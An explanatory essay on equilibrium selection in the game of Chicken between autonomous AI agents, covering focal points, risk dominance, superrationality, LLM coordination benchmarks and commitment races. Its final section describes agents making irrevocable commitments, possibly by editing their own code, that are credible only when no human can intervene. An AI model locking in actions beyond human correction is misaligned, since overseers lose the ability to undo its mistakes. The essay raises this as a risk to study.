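# Equilibrium selection and commitment between autonomous AI agents

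## The game of Chicken and its several equilibria

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Software agents, meaning programs that act on someone's behalf without asking at every step, can get into the same position over more ordinary matters.

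Suppose two companies share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that books machines for the night's work. At midnight each agent sends one request. It can claim the cluster's reserve machines on top of its usual ones, or leave the reserve alone. Neither agent sees the other's request before sending its own, and neither can withdraw its request afterward. If both leave the reserve alone, both jobs finish by morning. If only one claims it, that agent's job finishes early, while the other job has no reserve machines to use and runs late. If both claim it, the bookings conflict, the cluster stalls, and both companies lose the night's work.

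Each agent can either claim the reserve (*Dare*) or leave it (*Swerve*). If both dare, the outcome is called the *crash*. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. In each cell below, the first payoff is for the agent that picks the row, and the second is for the agent that picks the column.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

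Aumann (1987) chose these numbers for Chicken in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Garrido-Merchán (2026) still uses them in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* as the standard case of a game in which players want to act differently from each other.

### Three equilibria

A strategy is a player's plan for the game. It is pure if it specifies one action and mixed if it assigns a probability to each action. A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

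Chicken has two pure equilibria: the row agent dares and the column agent swerves, or the other way round. If its opponent swerves, an agent earns 7 by daring and 6 by swerving. If its opponent dares, the agent earns 0 by daring and 2 by swerving. Each agent's best reply is therefore the opposite of what the other does. In both equilibria, the agent that dares gets 7 and the one that swerves gets 2.

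There is also a mixed equilibrium. An agent has a reason to randomise only if both actions pay it the same, so one looks for the behaviour of the opponent that makes them equal. If the opponent swerves with probability *q*, then

- Swerve earns 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*,
- Dare earns 7*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 7*q*.

The two are equal when 3*q* = 2, so *q* = 2/3. The same calculation applies to the other agent. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent swerves with probability 2/3, dares with probability 1/3, and has an expected payoff of 14/3 (about 4.67). If they draw independently, they crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

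A payoff of 0 is a mild sort of disaster. To study worse ones, let the crash cost each agent *L*, so that the bottom right cell reads −*L*, −*L*. Write *p* for the probability that the opponent dares. Swerve now earns 6 − 4*p*, and Dare earns 7(1 − *p*) − *Lp*, which is 7 − (7 + *L*)*p*. Setting them equal gives (3 + *L*)*p* = 1, so in the mixed equilibrium each agent dares with probability

*p* = 1/(3 + *L*).

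With *L* = 0, this probability is 1/3, as found above. With *L* = 100, it is 1/103, just under one per cent, and the probability of a crash is 1/10,609.

| Cost of the crash, *L* | Each agent dares | Both dare | Payoff to each | Expected loss from crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/13 | 1/169 | 5.69 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 1/103 | 1/10,609 | 5.96 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,003 | about 1 in a million | 5.996 | 0.001 |

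### Why the mixed equilibrium gives false comfort

The table looks reassuring because, as the crash gets worse, the agents dare so much less often that the expected loss eventually shrinks and both payoffs approach the 6 of mutual swerving. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI safety risks as small games, describes this mixed equilibrium as "dominated by the catastrophic cost of mutual escalation". The severity of the crash does drive the probabilities, but the expected loss, *L*/(3 + *L*)², never exceeds 1/12. The mixed equilibrium also gives each agent more than the 4.5 it would expect from an equal chance of each pure equilibrium. A designer might reasonably settle for the mixed equilibrium if agents could be relied on to play it.

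Neither agent has a reason to stick to the mixed equilibrium. Both actions give an agent the same expected payoff there, so it does no better by daring with probability 1/103 than by daring never or always. That probability depends on the opponent's payoffs, because it is the one that makes the opponent indifferent between daring and swerving. A small error in an agent's beliefs is also enough to change what it does. Suppose *L* = 100 and an agent thinks its opponent dares one time in 200 instead of one time in 103. It then expects about 6.47 from daring and 5.98 from swerving, so it always dares. If its opponent makes the same mistake, the probability of a crash rises from 1 in 10,609 to certainty. The mistake comes from the prudent-sounding belief that the other agent is terrified of a crash.

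A further difficulty is what the probabilities mean. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) use an interpretation in which each player picks a definite action instead of tossing a coin, and the mixture describes the other player's uncertainty about that choice. They prove that if two players know the payoffs, know that both are rational (each maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs), and know each other's beliefs about what the other will do, then those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. The actions they choose need not form one. Two agents in Chicken may each believe that the other dares with probability 1/3, be correct about each other's beliefs, and still both dare, since either action is a best reply to that belief.

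Even when agents randomise, the crash probability is 1/9 only if their draws are independent, and Garrido-Merchán points out that independence is a property of the sampling code, not of the game. Two copies of one program that start their random number generators from the same seed will draw the same action, so they crash with probability 1/3. With *L* = 100, they crash about once in a hundred meetings, compared with once in ten thousand if their draws were independent.

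### Rational agents can crash

Each agent prefers the pure equilibrium in which it dares and collects 7. If each expects the equilibrium it prefers, both dare and crash, even though each expected a Nash equilibrium and made a best reply to what it expected.

Even highly rational agents who know each other to be rational may not foresee this, because that knowledge rules out little. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed this independently. They asked what one can infer about play from the players' rationality and what they know, without assuming that anyone's forecast is right. They called a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponent, where that belief gives weight only to strategies the opponent could justify by a belief of the same kind,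 and so on without end. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, a later paper, describes this as respecting "common knowledge of rationality", meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Bernheim justifies strategies by finding a cycle of conjectures. In Chicken, the row agent dares because it expects the column agent to swerve. It expects this because it thinks the column agent expects it to dare, and it thinks the column agent expects that because the column agent thinks the row agent expects it to swerve. This cycle can repeat forever without attributing a mistake in reasoning to either agent. The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged, so Dare is rationalizable for both agents. Swerve is also rationalizable, as the best reply to an opponent that dares. Common knowledge of rationality therefore removes neither action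 for either agent, and all four cells of the table survive, including the crash. Making the crash worse by increasing *L* does not change this, because an agent that is sure its opponent will swerve still prefers 7 to 6.

In the crash, each agent wrongly predicts what the other will do. Aumann and Brandenburger note that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other will do, their choices must form a Nash equilibrium. This leaves open how the players could come to know each other's choices. Aumann had already raised this problem with his own field, asking why a player should assume that the others will play their parts of an equilibrium, especially when there are several. Bernheim adds that no process can bring the players to an equilibrium in a game of this kind, because each makes a single, final choice. Repeating the game does not solve the problem, because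 players who know they will meet again are in a larger game and must choose strategies for the whole series, still without knowing what the other will choose.

This is the problem of equilibrium selection: which equilibrium will players reach when a game has more than one? In many games a poor selection does little harm, but in Chicken, players who aim for different equilibria can end up with the worst possible outcome.

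### Safe equilibria

An equilibrium is *safe* if it gives the crash zero probability. Only the two pure equilibria of Chicken are safe, because the mixed one gives the crash a positive probability for any finite *L*. A safe equilibrium can still be unfair, since it may give one agent 7 and the other 2 on every occasion. The agents therefore disagree over who gets the role worth 5 more.

Most people would pick mutual swerving for the agents, since it avoids a crash and its total payoff of 12 is the highest in the table. But it is not an equilibrium, because either agent gains 1 by switching to Dare while the other swerves. Promising to swerve would not fix this. Bernheim observes that a non-binding agreement on anything other than a Nash equilibrium is meaningless, because some player will have an incentive to break it. An agent that always swerves will never crash and will get at least 2,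 but an opponent that knows this will dare and get 7 every time.

The problem is worse for identical agents. Suppose each dares independently with the same probability *p*. They crash with probability *p*², which is zero only if both always swerve, and that is not an equilibrium. So two agents that behave alike and act independently have no equilibrium without a risk of crashing. They need either a way to take different roles, called symmetry breaking, or a signal that both receive and that links their choices. A rule for such signals can form a *correlated equilibrium*.

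### How Chicken differs from its neighbours

Three other two-player games are often discussed alongside Chicken, and it is easy to misapply lessons from one game to another. The payoffs here are again Garrido-Merchán's.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the better action whatever the other player does, so a rational player will defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would get more by cooperating. In Chicken, aggression is a best reply only to an opponent that gives way, so the difficulty is predicting what the opponent will do.

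The Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria. Two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, one who goes for it alone gets 1, and one who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt the stag, so more trust in each other would help them reach it. In Chicken, by contrast, an agent that becomes more confident that the other will swerve has more reason to dare.

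Battle of the Sexes is the game most similar to Chicken. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing. As in Chicken, each player has a favourite equilibrium, and they get the worst outcome if both insist on their own. In Battle of the Sexes they also get the worst outcome if both defer, because each goes alone to the event the other prefers. In Chicken, each player gets 6 if both defer, so mutual restraint looks like a solution even though it is not stable.

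### What acting at once and for good takes away

Two features of the cluster example cause most of the difficulty in selecting an equilibrium. One is that the agents move simultaneously, so neither can see the other's move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes static games, in which players choose at the same time, from dynamic games, in which they choose in a fixed order. If the row agent's request went in first and the column agent could read it, the row agent would dare and the column agent would swerve, to get 2 instead of 0. The selection problem would mostly disappear. Two requests sent an hour apart are still simultaneous in this sense if the later agent cannot see the earlier request.

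The other feature is irreversibility, which prevents an agent from correcting its own move. If the agents could withdraw their claims after seeing them collide, a clash would not have to be the final outcome. They might still get stuck, each waiting for the other to withdraw, and that wait can itself be a game of Chicken. But they would have time and some evidence about each other.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) shows how much the order of moves can matter in a related problem, the Dining Philosophers puzzle from computer science. Five agents sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five take the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat, a state known as deadlock. When the agents were language models acting simultaneously, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs ended in deadlock.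 When they acted in turn, three of the five models, including Gemini, never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%, largely because they kept waiting until time ran out.

This game differs from Chicken, the samples were small (20 or 30 runs per setting), and newer models have replaced all five. Agents could also put a fork back down, although a run counted as deadlocked as soon as the ring locked, so the results are mainly evidence about simultaneous moves and tell us very little about irreversible ones. The most informative result may be that agents choosing actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of simultaneous runs. That rate is lower than any language model's, although the gap to GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the problem to symmetry, since identical agents that follow the same deterministic rule and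 start by reaching left lock the ring on the first step. Random agents usually avoid this because they don't all reach for the same side.

### What may be different for AI agents

Game theorists developed these ideas for people, firms and states, and AI agents may differ from all of them in important ways. Many agents may be copies of one model, which makes it easier for them to predict each other and harder for them to take different roles. Their code may be open to inspection, so one agent could learn what another will do before it acts, and the assumption that they choose simultaneously would hold less well. They may also act too fast for a person to step in. At a million encounters a day, even the mixed equilibrium's crash rate of 1 in 10,609 comes to about 94 crashes daily. An agent may also be able to fix a rule that later versions of itself must follow. People can seldom bind their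 heirs this way, and if agents can, their threats will be more believable but their mistakes will also last longer.

Proposals for getting such agents to a safe equilibrium start from different items on that list. On the most optimistic view, capable agents can find one by reasoning alone, without a signal or a contract. Others expect the first agent to commit irrevocably to decide the outcome, which gives every agent a reason to hurry. Programs that can read each other might instead make conditional commitments, each depending on what the other has committed to. A shared random signal could determine which agent dares and which swerves. Advocates of safe Pareto improvements would leave the choice of equilibrium open and change the game so that no agent ends up worse off than in the original, however the original would have gone. Designers could also set rules of priority before the agents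 ever meet, like right-of-way rules at a road junction.

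## The view that capable agents can coordinate by reasoning alone

On this view, agents can select an equilibrium by reasoning alone if each works out what a sensible opponent expects and acts accordingly. People often do this with strangers. Copies of one AI model seem even better placed to do it, since each can examine its own thinking to learn how the other thinks.

### Options that stand out

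The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can coordinate without communicating. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Any place and time would work if both chose it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth is a *focal point*, an option that players choose because it stands out to all of them.

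Focal points can work even when interests conflict. Schelling also asked pairs of players to write down separate claims to a share of $100, and neither player got anything if the claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50. The game resembles Chicken because each player wants more, but both lose everything if they claim too much. However, the equal split is an equilibrium here, because a player whose opponent claims $50 can't do better than claim $50 too. The obvious equal outcome in Chicken is for both players to swerve, which is not an equilibrium.

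In Chicken, neither of the two pure equilibria, which both avoid a crash, stands out from the other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a unique focal point can arise. If the equilibria are sorted into groups whose members are interchangeable, and exactly one group has a single member, that member can serve as the focal point. Swapping the two agents turns one pure equilibrium into the other, so those two form one group. The mixed equilibrium is unchanged by the swap, so it forms its own group. By this test the mixed equilibrium stands out, but it carries a risk of a crash.

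### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted criteria that players could compute from the payoffs, without relying on what catches their attention. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) uses two. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if every player gets at least as much from it as from any other equilibrium, and some player gets more. *Risk dominance* favours the equilibrium that is safer to aim for when a player is unsure what the other will do. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from abandoning it alone.

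In the Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 3 if both hunt hares, so hunting the stag is payoff dominant. A hunter who switches alone from the stag to hares loses 1, and one who switches alone from hares to the stag loses 2, because a lone stag hunter gets only 1. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hares, so hunting hares is risk dominant.

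In Chicken, one pure equilibrium gives the agents 7 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 7, so neither is payoff dominant. Risk dominance compares the product of the agents' losses from deviating alone. In either equilibrium, the agent that dares would lose 1 by swerving (7 − 6) and the agent that swerves would lose 2 by daring (2 − 0), so both products are 2. If a crash gives each agent −*L* instead of 0, both products become 2 + *L*, so a worse crash doesn't break the tie. No criterion based only on payoffs can choose between the two equilibria, because swapping the agents' names turns one into the other and leaves the payoff table unchanged. Harsanyi and Selten held that players should treat games with the same structure in the same way, and only the mixed equilibrium of Chicken meets that requirement.

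Risk dominance breaks the tie when the agents' payoffs differ. Suppose a crash costs the row agent nothing and the column agent 10. If row dares and column swerves, row would lose 1 by switching and column would lose 12, for a product of 12. In the opposite equilibrium, row would lose 2 and column 1, for a product of 2. Risk dominance therefore selects the equilibrium in which the less vulnerable agent dares. Two agents that know each other's true costs could use this rule, but it gives each a reason to understate its own costs.

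### Reasoning as if the other agent were you

Hofstadter (1985) proposed a more radical idea, *superrationality*. A superrational player assumes that any other superrational player facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so it asks which answer would be best if everyone gave it. Hofstadter compared this to arithmetic. Schoolchildren "do not choose what 507 divided by 13 is" but work it out, and those who work it out correctly agree. He never published a full theory, according to LessWrong's entry on the subject, but his examples suggest that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if it also controlled the other player's policy.

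In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leads both players to cooperate. In Chicken, suppose that both agents dare independently with the same probability *p*. Each then expects

6(1 − *p*)² + 9*p*(1 − *p*) − *Lp*² = 6 − 3*p* − (3 + *L*)*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 0, so superrational agents always swerve and get 6 each.

But the answer depends on the payoffs. If a lone darer earned 11 instead of 7, the expression would become 6 + *p* − (7 + *L*)*p*², which is highest at *p* = 1/(14 + 2*L*). Superrational agents would then accept a small risk of crashing. They fare worse in Hofstadter's own "platonia dilemma", in which one of twenty people wins a billion dollars if exactly one of them sends a telegram. The superrational policy is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which succeeds only about 38% of the time.

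Readers objected to superrationality when gwern (2012) shared a transcription of Hofstadter's essays in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*. One of them, orthonormal, would cooperate with copies of himself without hesitation but defect against traditional game theorists, because they would not reason the same way. This objection is close to decisive for people. It is much weaker for two instances of one model with the same instructions, so superrationality looks more promising for AI agents than it did for Hofstadter's friends.

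The remaining disagreement is about how an agent should treat its own choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. If it expects its copy to swerve, it dares, to get 7. The copy reasons the same way, and they crash. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it compares 6 for both swerving with 0 for a crash, and swerves. Agents can therefore reach mutual swerving by reasoning alone only if they accept the evidential argument, or something like it, and are similar enough for it to apply. If an agent swerves for this reason against an opponent that merely resembles it, the opponent may dare, leaving the agent with 2.

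### Why copies cannot take different roles

Superrationality makes mutual swerving possible, but it cannot take identical agents to a safe equilibrium, in which one dares and the other swerves. Two deterministic copies with the same input choose the same action, and better reasoning does not help because both agents gain it equally. The same problem arises in *LoopBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language-model agents around a ring try to choose different colours from their neighbours. *LoopBench* leaves deterministic greedy algorithms out of its comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings.

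Randomness helps agents coordinate only to a limited extent. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that two agents drawing independently from the same distribution over *K* options choose different options with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*. The bound holds for any model, prompt or sampling temperature, as long as the agents share the distribution. In Chicken, *K* is 2, so copies can reach a safe equilibrium at most half the time. To reach that maximum, each must dare with probability 1/2, which means they crash a quarter of the time.

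### Labels that break the tie

The agents need some difference between them, but it can be unrelated to payoffs. The biologist John Maynard Smith called such a difference an *uncorrelated asymmetry*. His standard example is a contest between two animals over a territory that one of them already holds. Both value the territory equally and would suffer equally in a fight, but each knows whether it is the owner or the intruder. In the "bourgeois" strategy, an animal fights if it is the owner and retreats if it is the intruder.

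The same strategy works in Chicken. Suppose that each agent is the owner half the time and that its opponent follows the bourgeois rule. Its payoffs are then:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare as owner, swerve as intruder (bourgeois) | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Always swerve | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Always dare | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Swerve as owner, dare as intruder | 6 | 0 | 3 |

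Following the rule is the best reply to another agent that follows it, and two agents that both follow it never crash. Identical copies can follow it too, because the same program can act differently when one copy is told "you are the owner" and the other is told "you are the intruder".

A few bourgeois agents can invade a population that plays the mixed equilibrium, where the average payoff is 4.67. They do exactly as well as everyone else against the majority, and they get 4.5 against each other, while a mixing agent averages only 3.83 against them. The population therefore moves to the bourgeois agents' safe rule, although everyone ends up with a slightly lower payoff.

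The opposite rule, in which the intruder dares, is equally stable, and two agents that both follow it also average 4.5. If the agents follow different rules, they crash half the time and both swerve the other half, for an average of 3 with *L* = 0 and much less when a crash is severe. With a shared label, the agents therefore only need to pick the same rule in order to act differently. This should suit agents that reason alike.

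Both agents must also see the label and agree on who has it. In the cluster example, they could use "whoever registered with the cluster first" if both could look up the registration order, but not "whoever asked first", since neither can see when the other sent its request. Designers could set such a rule before the agents meet, but a population of agents may also arrive at one without designers.

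### How a population can settle on a rule

The best evidence that language models can form conventions comes from the naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a population each pick a word from a short list, and they get a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. Ashery and colleagues (2025) ran the game with language models that remembered only their last few interactions. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the populations reliably settled on one word, with no central coordination. Some settled on words that a single agent would be unlikely to choose, which *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* calls "collective bias".

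In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached consensus did so two to 28 times faster than the classical simulation of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. Six committed agents in a population of 24 also overturned a convention, replacing the established word within 162 interactions. This was a single run of one model, but it suggests that a company supplying a quarter of the agents in a market might be able to change a rule in its own favour.

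Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that Ashery's results may reflect what the models learned about the game in training. This matters a great deal for using the models to study how norms emerge, but less for avoiding crashes, since a rule learned in training coordinates agents as well as an invented one, provided that both agents learned the same rule.

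Population size may be a bigger concern. *In Search of Machine Normativity* also covers a study by Flint and colleagues (2026), who gave agents pairs of competing words and used four models' choice probabilities to simulate large populations. Above a threshold size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Populations built on different models could therefore settle on opposite rules, which would cause no trouble until their members met. An overview of this research, *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), also describes work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents could agree on an arbitrary binary choice only in groups below a critical size.

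All these experiments reward agents for matching and give them many rounds to learn. They are evidence that agents could settle on a rule for Chicken over time, but not that two agents could find one in a single encounter.

### One-shot games between copies

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested single encounters in self-play, where copies of one model play each other. It covered 13 models and about 53,000 games. The researchers told each copy that its counterpart ran the same model, showed it the payoff table and instructed it to maximise its own reward. Each copy then gave a probability for each action. The copies could not communicate and had no history to learn from. The two-player games came in seven scored types, with two to ten actions per player. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not be mistaken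 for coordination.

They scored each result by comparing the players' joint payoff *a* with three benchmarks: the joint payoff *N* of the worst symmetric equilibrium, the best joint payoff in the table *O*, and the worst *W*. The score is (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) otherwise. Applied to the Chicken table used here, with *L* = 0, it gives:

| Result | Joint payoff | Score |
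|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 12 | 1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 9.33 | 0 |
| One dares, one swerves | 9 | −0.04 |
| Both dare | 0 | −1 |

A pair of agents that reaches a safe equilibrium every time would score just below zero. A high score in Chicken therefore shows mutual restraint, which superrationality predicts, and provides very little information about equilibrium selection.

On this measure, most of the 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download, here with 1 to 14 billion parameters) scored near zero in Chicken. The lowest score was −0.21, and the two highest were 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The two hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types of game, including Chicken, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also had strongly positive results.

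Anti-coordination games, in which both players gain by choosing different actions, are a better test of whether copies can take different roles. They were the hardest type for the open-weight models. Gemma 3 12B, the best of them in Chicken, scored below −0.5, as did Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, which means that the copies kept choosing the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna again scored at least 0.86. If every mismatch has the same payoff, copies that draw independently from one distribution can do no better than choose at random, which scores zero, so something must have distinguished the GPT copies. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and the model most likely used those labels, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the agents as having no player index to break the tie.

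The gap between hosted and open-weight models was large in Chicken and anti-coordination but small or reversed in some games that reward matching. Sinishaw and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the models' capability from the effect of how providers run them. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success. The researchers left the hosted models out of their team games because of cost. When teams had three actions, most of the remaining models scored below the Nash benchmark.

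### Agreement without effort

Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 participants in each of two experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, each with a list of options. In the "pick" version, respondents chose an option. In the "guess" version, they predicted a partner's choice. In the "coordinate" version, the two partners earned points only if their choices matched. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The measure is the probability that two randomly drawn respondents chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice therefore gives about 1, and complete agreement on a list of five gives 5.

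| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people in most of these comparisons, but they agree almost as much when they aren't asked to coordinate, whereas people's agreement rises sharply once they have a reason to. Much of the models' success seems to come from giving similar answers in general, which hurts them in a game that rewards different ones. The table also pools answers within a family of related models. When Aharon and colleagues mixed families, people did clearly better in Nottingham.

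More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. When asked to choose among several years, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime. Telling the models to answer as someone from the relevant city raised their scores considerably.

In a further experiment, the Bargaining Table, the players' interests conflict. Two players sit at different squares on a board and assign each of several discs to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. They are also penalised if each assigns the disc to the other, so the game is closer to Battle of the Sexes than to Chicken. Pairs of people earned a combined 51.5 across the games. GPT-oss-120B, paired with recorded human choices, reached about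 61, while two greedy players would have lost 41.6. Distance is a useful label here, because a simple cooperative rule gives each disc to the nearer player.

### Matching and differing

If agents could predict their copies by examining themselves, they should coordinate better when told that they face a copy. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for free, or pay 5 to reveal the animal. The other player guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 if the guess is right and loses 10 if wrong. Nothing in the game determines whether the light means cat or dog, so without a prior agreement the sensible choice is to pay. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each regarded its own convention as the usual or natural one. When GPT-5.2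 was told that its partner was an identical copy, the share of cases in which it paid to reveal the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it instead turned on the light regardless of the animal. It had become more confident in a shared convention that did not exist. Greater reasoning effort made some models more careful and others less careful.

Yuan and colleagues ran both kinds of task with one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Two copies had ten steps to collect eight targets. Using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, they succeeded in 96.7% of episodes when both had to select the same target at once, but in 40.7% when they had to select different targets. This was even though they could try again after a collision, unlike agents in a one-shot game of Chicken. Asking each copy to predict the other raised success on this second task to 72.7% but lowered it on the matching task to 86.7%.

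The copies were already labeled Leader and Follower, but in a separate test at temperature zero, they completed no episodes of the task that required different targets when they had only these labels. Agents need to attach a rule to the labels before they can use them to break a tie. When the prompt told each copy to work out a division of the targets and take the part that matched its role, success rose to 99.3%.

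## The view that the first to commit decides, and the race this creates

A label such as "whoever registered first" prevents a crash only if both agents follow the same rule about it. An agent can do without a shared rule by making a *commitment*, a step that irreversibly fixes its later action. If one agent visibly commits to Dare, the other does best to swerve, and they reach a safe equilibrium. But each agent would rather be the one that commits, so both may rush. If both commit to Dare before either sees the other's commitment, they crash.

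### How binding oneself helps

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered disputes in which both sides would be better off with any of several agreements than with none. Each side gives way only if it believes that the other will not. That belief depends on what the other believes, so the reasoning about beliefs never ends. Schelling's solution was for one side to give up its own freedom of choice, irreversibly and in full view of the other.

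In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as a final offer achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more. Suppose the buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth. A seller who learns of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

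The same device works in Chicken. Suppose the row agent signs a contract to forfeit an amount *b* if it swerves. Daring still earns 7 or −*L*, but swerving now earns 6 − *b* or 2 − *b*. If *b* is greater than 2 + *L*, row does better by daring whatever column does, so it never swerves and never pays the forfeit. The forfeit must exceed 2 when *L* = 0 and 102 when *L* = 100.

Schelling pointed out that a contract may only bring another person into the negotiation, because the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A software agent might have a better commitment device, such as code that sends its claim at midnight and that nobody can change before then.

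### A leader and a follower

Suppose row can commit and column sees the commitment before choosing. Column then faces one of two simple decisions:

| Row has committed to | Column gets by swerving | Column gets by daring | Column's best reply | Row gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 2 | −*L* | Swerve | 7 |
| Swerve | 6 | 7 | Dare | 2 |

Row can work this out in advance, so it commits to Dare, and column swerves. Making the crash worse would only strengthen column's reason to swerve. They avoid a crash, but the outcome is as unfair as it could be, with 7 for the leader and 2 for the follower.

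Column could instead plan to dare whatever row does, in which case row's best reply is to swerve. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent would gain by changing its own plan. But if row dared anyway, column would have to crash on purpose to carry out its plan, and would do better to swerve. Game theorists usually discard such equilibria and keep only *subgame perfect* ones, in which every planned reply would still be the best one when the time came. In Chicken with a leader and a follower, that leaves only the outcome in which the leader dares and the follower swerves. The discarded equilibrium becomes relevant again if the follower can bind itself to its plan.

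In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a commitment of this kind as equivalent to moving first. The outcome still depends on the second player, and the commitment works only by changing what that player expects, so he warned against thinking of it as a foot race, which the fastest runner wins under the rules. In the earlier essay he compared such a commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who had the final opportunity to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that opportunity to the other driver, but the tactic works only if the other driver realises this.

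Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), recalled continually seeing commitment used as a tactic during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. In the simulated nuclear crises that language models played in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), explicit reasoning about commitment appeared in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's.

### Commitments that cross

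Schelling also saw how the tactic could fail. He imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other person can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that people in this society must bargain by letter. A promise binds its author as soon as he signs, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible positions, which is the equivalent of a crash in Chicken.

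This possibility gives people a reason to hesitate before committing. It also gives an advantage to anyone known to be unable to receive messages, because news of others' commitments cannot stop that person from committing. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment behind it, but they may disagree about how, since the outcome depends on how they undo it. In the cluster example they could not undo it at all, because neither agent can withdraw its request.

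Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit. Most methods are ambiguous or only work in certain circumstances. People must often have missed good bargains as a result, but the difficulty has probably also kept some of them from committing to incompatible demands. AI agents may lack that protection if they can commit by editing their own code.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that commitments can both cause and reduce risk. Being able to commit generally makes an agent stronger if it commits carefully. But others may believe an AI agent's commitment only to the extent that no human can intervene. This gives people a reason to hand over more control to the agent, which makes a mistaken commitment harder to correct.

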